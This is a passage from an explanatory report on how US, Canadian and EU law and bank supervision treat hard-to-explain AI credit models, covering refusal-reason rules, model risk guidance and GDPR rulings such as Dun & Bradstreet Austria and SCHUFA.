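The second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons for refusal, such as insufficient income. A lender may use the checklist only if it includes the real reason. Otherwise the lender must change the form or write the reason under "other", rather than choose the closest item.

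The CFPB gave examples of how specific a lender's reasons should be. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believes that people in that profession will earn less. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods she bought. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company had reduced customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

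These examples matter for models that use hundreds of unusual variables. A developer may group the variables into a few broad categories, such as "purchasing history", so that a post hoc method gives more stable results. The explanation might then be more reliable but still too vague to satisfy the CFPB.

### Withdrawal and what survived

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives three reasons. The CFPB now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. And it did not think that anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and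 planned to keep reviewing the documents.

The notice also contains a general version of an objection lenders can make, that the circulars went beyond existing law. The CFPB said that many of its guidance documents had adopted interpretations that conflicted with the statutes and had imposed burdens without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. It did not say that either AI circular had done so.

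The objection is weak against the first circular. Regulation B already required accurate and specific reasons for every refusal, with no exception for complex models, so a lender that could not identify its reasons could not comply even before the CFPB published the circular. The wording of the circular's warning about post hoc methods was new, but it is hard to see how a lender could know that its reasons were accurate without checking them.

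The second circular is more open to challenge. If a lender can write "length of residence" without further detail, it can argue that "purchasing history" should be acceptable too. The CFPB's best reply is the commentary on Regulation B's sample forms, which says that a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The regulation lets a lender leave out how a factor counted but requires it to identify the factor. If the model scored visits to pawn shops, "purchasing history" does not identify the factor. That seems the better reading of the regulation, although Regulation B does not settle how narrow the description must be. The CFPB wrote only that the vague versions would "likely" be insufficient.

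The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumer lawyers, emphasises that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary did not change (NCLC, 2025). It regards the withdrawal as a pause in the CFPB's use of the documents and notes that a future director could restore them as easily as the current one withdrew them. Lawyers can also still use their reasoning in court. NCLC advocates for consumers, but it is right about the legal position. The CFPB acknowledged when it issued the circulars that they did not bind lenders, so withdrawing them could not remove a duty that came from elsewhere.

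The practical effect is larger, because the CFPB does not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. A lender that sends vague letters now has less reason to fear the CFPB. Other authorities can still act, including state attorneys general, bank supervisors and the Federal Trade Commission, and refused applicants can sue.

A rule that the CFPB issued in April 2026, effective 21 July, changed Regulation B but also left the duty in place. According to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes liability for policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which is highly critical of the rule, lists refusal notices among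 the provisions that the rule does not change.

Several organisations are challenging the rule in court through the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They object to the three changes and to how the CFPB made them, so the duty to give reasons should remain whichever side wins.

The rule could nevertheless make accurate reasons more important. Under the new text, someone alleging discrimination must show that the lender intended it. Using a neutral factor counts as discrimination only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a protected group. An applicant without access to the model may have little initial evidence beyond the reasons in her refusal letter.

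### Enforcement by a state

Massachusetts is one state that acted after the CFPB stepped back. In July 2025, Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI in its lending decisions. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models properly for discriminatory effects and had for a time automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. It also alleged that Earnest had sent refused applicants notices that gave inaccurate reasons.

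No court ruled on these allegations, so the settlement is not a precedent for how accurate a computed reason for refusal has to be. It still gives lenders an incentive to keep checking their refusal letters. A lender that operates nationally has to consider the strictest of the states that are actively enforcing, as well as the CFPB.

### Whether computed reasons are accurate

Lenders that use black-box models usually rely on post hoc methods to find the reasons for a refusal, so the share of refusals they can actually explain depends on how often those reasons are correct.

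In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with some free ones, on models that predict whether borrowers will default. Some tools reliably identified factors that drove the models' predictions, even when the models were complex. But the tools varied in quality, and none was best at everything. The study is several years old and gives no general error rate that a lender could apply to its own letters. Its results suggest that lenders can sometimes find accurate reasons for a complex model's refusals, but cannot assume that any explanation tool they buy will comply with the law.

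Regulation B excuses certain inadvertent errors, such as clerical or electronic mistakes that occur despite reasonable precautions. A lender would probably struggle to use that excuse for an error rate it had already measured and accepted.

Unlike the applicant, the lender can rerun the model. Before sending a refusal letter, it could replace the factors named in the letter with typical values for approved applicants and see whether the model would now approve her. If the result is still a refusal, something else may have mattered more, and a loan officer could investigate. The lender would then identify some residual decisions that would otherwise have been unnoticed errors.

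The test is useful but can mislead. A letter may fail it despite correctly naming the main factors, because ten minor ones that each count slightly against the applicant can together keep the refusal in place. A letter can also pass while omitting a principal reason. In the example with the 25% default risk, changing only the debts lowers the risk to 6%, so a letter that mentions only debts would pass. Yet by the Shapley calculation, credit history mattered almost as much, and leaving it out could breach Regulation B. A careful lender would therefore also test the factors that its letter does not mention.

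## Bank supervision of models that are hard to explain

A bank supervisor can accept a model that the bank can only partly explain. The supervisor wants to know whether the bank understands the model well enough to rely on it, and good test results can make up for some missing explanations. Current US guidance sets no minimum share of decisions that a bank must be able to explain.

### What a supervisor wants to know

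Supervisors try to prevent banks from failing, and a bad model can cost a bank a great deal of money. If a model underestimates the risk of high debt for every mortgage applicant, the bank will lend to too many people who later default and set aside too little money to cover the losses. The bank's refusal letters could still be accurate, because debt may be the main reason the model rejected an applicant even if the model gives debt too little weight.

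Supervisors therefore look at the model as a whole, which is separate from the bank's duty to give each refused applicant a reason.

Explanations still matter to supervisors. In a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues trace the concern to 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was preparing to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. The committee warned that a black box that a bank's staff did not understand well would give no confidence in the results. A bank that knows why its model favours certain borrowers can also ask whether those reasons will hold in a recession.

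### The United States guidance of April 2026

From 2011, the main American guidance on the subject was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

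Under the guidance, a model deserves closer scrutiny if it affects a large portfolio or serves an important purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. Complexity also adds to a model's risk. The agencies describe four main kinds of check:

- Conceptual soundness. The bank examines the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the tests that the developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis. The bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. If the errors persistently exceed the bank's own limits, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
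- Ongoing monitoring. The bank keeps checking the model as its products, customers and market conditions change.
- Effective challenge. Experts who are independent of the developers criticise the model, and they have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

Limited explainability causes the most trouble for the check on conceptual soundness. A validator can check whether the points for each factor in a traditional scorecard make sense, but can't do the same with a neural network's thousands of internal values, which mean nothing individually. The agencies address this in one sentence, saying that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theoretical construction.

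They do not define either alternative. An interpretability measure could be a set of Shapley values averaged over all applicants, which would show which factors influence the model most overall. If postcode ranked first, the validator would have reason to investigate. In benchmarking, the bank runs a second, often simpler, model on the same applicants and examines the cases where the two disagree.

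The word "or" matters because benchmarking compares outputs, so a bank could do it thoroughly without explaining any decisions. A bank that can explain 60% of its model's decisions and has strong test results may therefore be in a better position with its supervisor than one that can explain 95% and has weak results.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the agencies suggest controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, and telling the people who rely on it about its limitations. The agencies wrote this advice for models that have not been fully validated, whether or not anyone can explain them. But a bank could sensibly treat unexplained decisions the same way, for instance by capping the size of the loans that a black box may approve.

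The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the new guidance also defines "model" more narrowly, leaving out fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This probably excludes a bank's policy of refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, but the rules in a hybrid model are probably still covered because an algorithm derives them from data on past borrowers.

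### How much force the guidance has

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that cannot explain its model therefore faces no action under the guidance, but it could face action if the model exposes it to losses it failed to foresee.

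Banks may treat the guidance as compulsory anyway. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label, and examiners will keep asking about models under the guidance that replaced it. The prediction about examiners is fair, but a bank can now point to a written statement if an examiner's only objection is that the bank did not follow the guidance.

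The OCC had set a more explicit test in a 2021 handbook. It expected banks to determine whether a model's explainability was appropriate for its use, at least where the model's conceptual soundness was difficult to evaluate. It also directed examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. The OCC rescinded the handbook on the day the new guidance came out, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), and SR 26-2 contains no equivalent.

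### Checking results instead of reasons

Outcomes analysis is probably the best substitute for explanation, but a bank can easily miss problems in its residual decisions if it tests all its decisions together. The lender described earlier decides 100,000 applications with 90% coverage. It approves 80,000 people, including 4,000 of the 10,000 whose decisions it cannot explain. Suppose it compares predicted and actual defaults a few years later:

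| Approved applicants | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained decisions | 76,000 | 2,280 (3%) | 2,280 (3%) |
| Residual decisions | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 320 (8%) |
| All decisions | 80,000 | 2,480 (3.10%) | 2,600 (3.25%) |

Defaults overall are about 5% higher than the model predicted, a gap many banks would accept, but among the residual decisions they are 60% higher. A lender can run this test only if it knows which of its decisions are residual, as a lender with a hybrid model does.

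The lender also cannot tell whether the 6,000 residual applicants it refused would have repaid, because they never received loans. The model could be wrong about half of them without affecting any number in the table. To check these refusals, the lender could approve a small random sample of such applicants, or look at how they later repaid other lenders. Otherwise, its outcomes analysis covers only the approvals, which are the decisions that least need an explanation.

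### Why existing rules fit complex models poorly

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote in September 2025, so the American texts they studied were SR 11-7 and the OCC's handbook. Many of the guidelines assume explainability without mentioning it. Regulators typically expect directors to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them, and developers to document the models' logic.

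A strict reading of such rules would exclude deep neural networks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Dutch example. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements need models with "plausible and intuitive" results, but an AI model's estimate can look odd and still be better than the traditional one. A validator who cannot see why the model produced such an estimate has no quick way to tell whether it is a mistake.

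Complex models cause several other difficulties:

- Some models update themselves as new data arrive, and the rules on approving changes to a model do not make clear which updates count as a change.
- A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it picks each word partly at random.
- For some new uses of generative AI, banks have no set of correct answers to test the model against.
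- Most guidelines do not distinguish between what a director, a customer and a supervisor each need to understand.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also find it somewhat ironic that the rules make explainability most important for the models that lack it. Banks must check riskier models more strictly, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. This seems less of a flaw than they suggest, because supervisors have good reason to worry most about important models that nobody understands, even if the resulting standard is hard to meet.

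Supervision is harder when banks buy models from outside suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute to models from outside suppliers. National rules differ on what a bank should do if a supplier refuses to reveal how its model works. SR 11-7 let banks rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the effect on the outputs. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand a supplier's model must treat it as unfit for purpose.

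SR 26-2 stays closer to the American and Japanese approach. The bank should understand the supplier's model, including its design and the data behind it, and should monitor its results. But the agencies recognise that the bank may never see the code.

### The limits of explanation methods

Banks can try to explain these models with post hoc methods, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that an explanation may not hold for a wider population, even if the method is supposed to describe the model as a whole. For example, a bank might find that income was the most important factor in the model's decisions about last year's applicants, then expand into a region where the model relies mainly on something else. A supervisor who read only last year's analysis would wrongly conclude that income was the main factor there too.

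A bank could document a model completely and its supervisor might still not understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Supervisors will need more training, and even simple models can be difficult for them.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that banks use several explanation methods together, because a single method may not be informative enough. This should help a validator notice when an explanation is unreliable, but not decide which of two conflicting explanations to believe.

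### Safeguards for models that nobody can fully explain

Under the proposals of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. It could do so by comparing the two in a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs. If the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the bank use it without fully meeting the explainability standard. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would also need safeguards:

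- Stability testing. The bank tests the model often to check that its results are stable and repeatable. Outside testers may do the same.
- Monitoring. The bank watches the model's outputs to see whether they stay consistent as conditions vary.
- Stronger controls. The bank improves its risk management, its control of data and its human oversight.
- Disclosure of adjustments. The bank reveals how it made the model more reliable, for example by having a language model draw its answers from a fixed set of documents.
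- Circuit breakers. The model stops automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions.
- Readiness to stop. Where a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank must be able to withdraw the model as soon as it finds a relevant flaw.

These measures would help a bank find and contain failures, but they would not explain any decisions. Human oversight is the least certain to help, because a reviewer who cannot see why a model refused someone has little basis for overruling it. Being ready to stop using a model also costs money, because the bank would have to keep an older model or enough trained staff to take over at short notice.

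Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat models used to calculate capital as a separate case. A supervisor might allow complex models only for certain types of risk or loan, or it might set a stricter floor on their results. Suppose the regulator's standard method requires $100 million of capital for a group of loans and the floor is 80% of that amount. The bank must then hold at least $80 million, even if its own model calculates $50 million. The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, even if nobody understands how the model works.

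The International Association of Insurance Supervisors has suggested another option, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include in their review. An insurer could use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. If the traditional model is interpretable and makes every decision, then every decision can be explained. The insurer gives up some accuracy but can use the complex model to find patterns that the traditional one misses.

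### Whether better predictions justify weaker explanations

The main argument for allowing hard-to-explain models is that a ban would prevent banks from using more accurate tools, which lead to fewer bad loans and wrongful refusals. In the home-equity test described earlier, the black box was more accurate than a decision tree that decided every case.

That comparison overstates the trade-off, because a hybrid model on the same data recovered more than half of the difference while explaining most decisions. Banks that ask for an exception should have to include a hybrid in their comparison. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Canada's bank regulator and the Global Risk Institute believe complex models are not always more accurate.

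Performance is also much easier to establish for some uses than others. A bank usually learns of a fraud model's mistakes within weeks, whereas mortgage defaults can take years to appear. A model of losses in a severe recession may go a decade without a real test. Until then, the bank has to judge the model largely by whether its reasoning makes sense, which is difficult if nobody can follow it. Testing on varied scenarios helps, but someone has to think of the right ones.

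Another objection is that the trade weakens accountability. If nobody at the bank knows why the model behaves as it does, directors can blame the model when it fails, and the experts responsible for effective challenge can do little except compare numbers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal to allow exceptions.

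Even when a model is hard to explain, supervisors can hold directors responsible for choosing it, setting its limits and reacting to warning signs. This works reasonably well for losses that show up in the accounts, but less well for discrimination. A bank that doesn't understand its model can still measure whether it refuses one group more often, but it will struggle to find out why or to show that the difference is justified.

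The trade seems reasonable for uses such as fraud detection, where errors surface quickly and staff can investigate each alert. It is hardest to justify for capital models, because their errors may stay hidden until a crisis and the bank has a financial interest in concluding that a model producing a low capital figure performs better.

### Canada's more explicit approach

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) sets more explicit expectations for explainability than SR 26-2 does. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk is due to apply in 2027. Under the November 2023 draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, a bank should be able to explain how an AI model arrived at an outcome, and validators should make sure that the relevant people can understand the model.

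In separate 2023 work with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI identified four considerations for deciding how much explanation is needed: what needs explaining, who needs the explanation, how important the use is and how complex the model is. A bank that used a neural network to sort its incoming mail might need only a general explanation for its technical staff. If it used a similar network to approve mortgages, loan officers and validators would need to know what drove the results.

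An American bank would also examine the mortgage model more closely, but under SR 26-2 it could respond mainly with more testing. Under OSFI's approach, the explanation itself has to improve as the stakes rise, which gives a Canadian bank a stronger reason to choose an interpretable model for important decisions. None of the four considerations gives a minimum percentage, so a bank with a hybrid would have to persuade OSFI that its coverage was high enough for the use.

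### Generative AI and the OCC's framework for examiners

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and act with some independence. The American agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to choose suitable controls through their own governance. The guidance still covers older types of AI, including the neural networks that many lenders use to score applicants.

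The exclusion left the least guidance for some of the models that are hardest to explain. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary of a May OCC report, the OCC expected that banks might use generative and agentic AI more for important financial decisions, and it listed lack of explainability and difficulty with validation among the challenges.

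In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December. Regulators had already begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

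The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for its own examiners. The title is the agency's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The framework advises examiners to focus on what could happen if a system fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. These matter more than the system's technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

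When a bank rates a system's risk, it may consider explainability along with other factors, such as whether the system's actions are reversible. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework's suggestions include having a person approve outputs before the bank acts on them, or having someone with the power to intervene monitor the system. Banks may also track both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. That advice suits decisions the system cannot explain, since an average can hide a small group of bad ones.

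The OCC recognises that an opaque model can make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome, and that using AI does not change the bank's legal obligations, including its duty to tell applicants why it refused them.

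## Automated decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right to an explanation when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Each person holds this right separately, so an organisation does not satisfy it by explaining most of its decisions, and it cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The right generally does not apply when a human genuinely makes the decision. An organisation that has staff make the decisions it finds hardest to explain may therefore owe no explanation for them under the GDPR.

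### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had used an automated credit assessment and judged her insufficiently creditworthy. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to ask for "meaningful information about the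 logic involved".

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with a finding that she could not afford €10 a month. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain further. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that the remaining information was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then decided that the company had already disclosed enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

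### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice found "a genuine right to an explanation" of individual decisions in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Lawyers could previously doubt that this right existed, because the GDPR mentions it only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself. The right covers how the mechanism works and why it produced a particular person's result, so a general description of the model is not enough.

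The Court derived this from the right to contest an automated decision. A person who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot argue against it effectively, so the explanation has to be one she can use. A company therefore cannot just send her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

This only partly follows the expert appointed by the Vienna court, who wanted CK to receive the data used, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The company would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. A statistician could do a lot with this information, but CK probably could not. Some of the items, such as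 her own values, could still form part of a readable explanation.

The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the explanation has to be faithful, in the terms used here. The Court did not discuss post hoc methods, but a lender would struggle to defend a method that it knew to be wrong for one applicant in ten, because some of its letters would describe principles that the model never applied. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference if its real assessment of CK differed from the one based on equal weights.

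A lender that lets a black box make its 10,000 residual decisions alone must therefore be ready to explain any of them that significantly affects the applicant. Unlike the American duty to explain credit denials, the European right to an explanation also covers approvals, so someone approved at a high interest rate could ask for one if the rate affected her enough. A lender that can explain every refusal but only some approvals faces less legal risk in the United States than in Europe, though most requests will presumably come from people it has refused.

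In addition to the explanation, the same recital calls for sound statistical procedures and measures that keep the risk of error low, so good test results do not replace the explanation.

### Explaining what would have changed the result

The Court of Justice suggested that the company might explain a credit profile well enough by telling CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, for example "we would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for two years".

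The suggestion is important for residual decisions because a lender can produce such a statement without understanding its model. The lender changes one fact about the applicant, runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes. In the earlier example, the lender refused an applicant only because she had both high debts and a short credit history. It can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if either her debts or the length of her credit history had been typical. It does not need to work out how much each factor contributed to her risk, a question that had no clear answer.

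If courts accept explanations of this type, many decisions that seemed unexplainable become explainable, and the share of decisions a lender can explain could rise steeply without any change to its model. That share depends as much on what counts as an explanation as on the technology.

A true counterfactual also cannot leave out a second reason for refusal, as some other explanations do. The family that applied for public housing learned that its assets were too high, but not that it would also be refused for owning a home. A counterfactual would have had to mention both, because changing the assets alone would not have changed the result.

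The method has weaknesses. Hundreds of different changes might reverse a black box's refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention. It could pick one that the applicant cannot make, or one that hides an embarrassing factor. Changing one fact can also change another. For example, an applicant who pays off her debts may have to empty the savings account that counted in her favour. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

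The Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, and it also required the company to let CK understand which of her data it had used. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), it added that she must understand how the company had used them. A single sentence about debts would not tell an applicant that the model had also considered her address. A careful lender would list the data that the model used and give several counterfactuals, including at least one that the applicant could act on.

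### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. Austrian law supported this defence by normally denying people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets.

The Court of Justice ruled that a country may not decide in advance whether protecting trade secrets or other people's data outweighs a person's right to an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would expose either must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR, protecting trade secrets should not result in a refusal to tell the person anything.

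This procedure also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that the right would be worthless if CK could not check what the company told her, since the company could then tell her anything. The Court did not give her a way to check this herself, beyond her right to see whether the data about her are correct. But a judge who has the secret material can compare it with what the company told her, and data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need from companies.

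This kind of inspection works well for a secret scorecard. With a neural network, the judge would probably need an expert to run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data.

### When a score counts as the decision

A company that calculates scores can argue that the bank or phone operator using the score makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued this after a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, it would owe people in her position no explanation. The bank could not give them one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

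In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a determining role, even though someone at the bank formally made the decision.

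The Court also read Article 22 as a ban on automated decisions that applies whether or not anyone objects, although its wording, a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, could be read as allowing them until someone does. The ban has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, and SCHUFA therefore needed an exception for every score on which its customers relied strongly. The Court left the German court to decide whether a provision of German data protection law supplied one, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* notes.

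### Sending the residual decisions to a person

A lender could respond to these rulings by letting an interpretable model decide the easy applications and giving the other 10,000 to loan officers. The interpretable model's decisions fall under Article 22, and the lender can explain them. Whether the rest do depends on what the officers do with the black box:

| Who decides the residual application | Automated decision under Article 22? | GDPR right to an explanation? |
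|---|---|---|
| The black box alone | Yes | Yes |
| An officer who almost always follows the black box's score | Very probably | Very probably |
| An officer who weighs the score against other evidence | Probably not | Probably not |
| An officer who never sees a score | No | No |

In the last two rows, the applicant keeps other rights, including the right to see her data and have errors corrected. But she can no longer insist on an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), which guarantees one only for decisions covered by Article 22. Oddly, applicants lose this right as soon as the lender adds genuine human review to decisions that are hard to explain, but keep it when their decisions are easy to explain. The best defence of the rule is that applicants can ask an officer who has formed her own view for her reasons, but the GDPR does not oblige her to give them.

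The second row needs some argument because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the Court of Justice relied partly on the gap between them. A lender that runs both the model and the loan desk has all the information, so that gap does not exist. The Court's other reason still applies, which is that an organisation should not be able to escape Article 22 by describing a score as preparation for a decision when the score in fact determines it. A court could also reach the same result by finding that the decision was automated, because an officer who follows every score adds nothing to it.

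### When the human's part is real

In the largest recent case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions about its drivers. The case began when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 of them. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, Uber temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated them when customers gave low ratings. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

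The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists this failure under Article 13 of the GDPR. Uber is appealing. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who strongly disagrees with the decision and maintains that Uber's policies include human reviews.

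Some of these deactivations may have been easy to explain. If a driver's rating fell below a fixed threshold, Uber could tell him so in one accurate sentence. The decision could still be unlawful, because Article 22 limits which decisions an organisation may automate, even if it can explain every one of them.

For some automated decisions, Article 22 requires safeguards that include the right to request a review. A decision is still automated if a person reviews it only after the driver has lost his account and asked for a review. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

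The Uber case leaves open how much a human must do, because the authority found that no human was involved. The authority addressed that question in draft guidance of March 2025. As PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes it, the person reviewing a decision must be able in practice to overrule the algorithm and must do so when the case calls for it.

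Reviewers can fail this test even when they act in good faith. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) wrote that people tend to trust a computer's advice, a habit known as automation bias. They may lack the time, context or skill to judge the case themselves, and following the computer also lets them avoid some of the responsibility. Residual decisions make these problems worse, because the officer gets the most difficult applications together with a score that nobody can explain to her.

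A lender could measure the officers' influence. Suppose the black box recommends refusing 6,000 of the 10,000 residual applicants and the officers refuse 5,900 of them, or 98%. That looks very much like the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment, but the officers might have refused the same applicants without seeing the score. To check, the lender could hide the score on a random sample of files. If the officers then refused only 75% of the applicants whom the black box would refuse, they would have refused about 4,500 of the 6,000 on their own, and the score would account for roughly 1,400 refusals. No regulator requires this test, but its results would be much better evidence than a policy document stating that officers exercise independent judgement.

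### Public bodies in France

France has a stricter rule for decisions by public bodies. A 2018 law allowed these bodies to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone, and the Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld the provision subject to conditions (decision 2018-765 DC). The body must state in its decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who appeals is entitled to a new decision that is not based only on the algorithm, and the algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

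The Council also required the body to understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed her case. It concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

This last prohibition does not cover a neural network that stays fixed after training, because such a network does not revise its own rules. Nor does it cover a model that engineers retrain every month, if the body checks and approves each new version. But the duty to explain applies to fixed models too. A tax office, for example, may let a fixed network decide a claim alone only where it can explain in detail to the claimant why the network decided as it did, and it is doubtful that a few counterfactuals would count as an explanation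 "in detail".

The Council's decision still allows an official to consult a black box and then decide for herself. It is fairly clear that a public body with a hybrid model may decide cases using the interpretable rules alone, if they meet the other conditions, but an official has to decide the remaining cases. The ruling does not bind private lenders, who have to follow only the GDPR and the rules for their industry.

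### Consumer credit since November 2026

For most consumer loans, EU lenders generally can no longer avoid having to explain a decision by adding a human. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis of the decision. A lender that sends its residual applications to an officer along with a black box's score must therefore still explain the assessment. Consumers can also give the lender their point of view and ask for a review of the decision.

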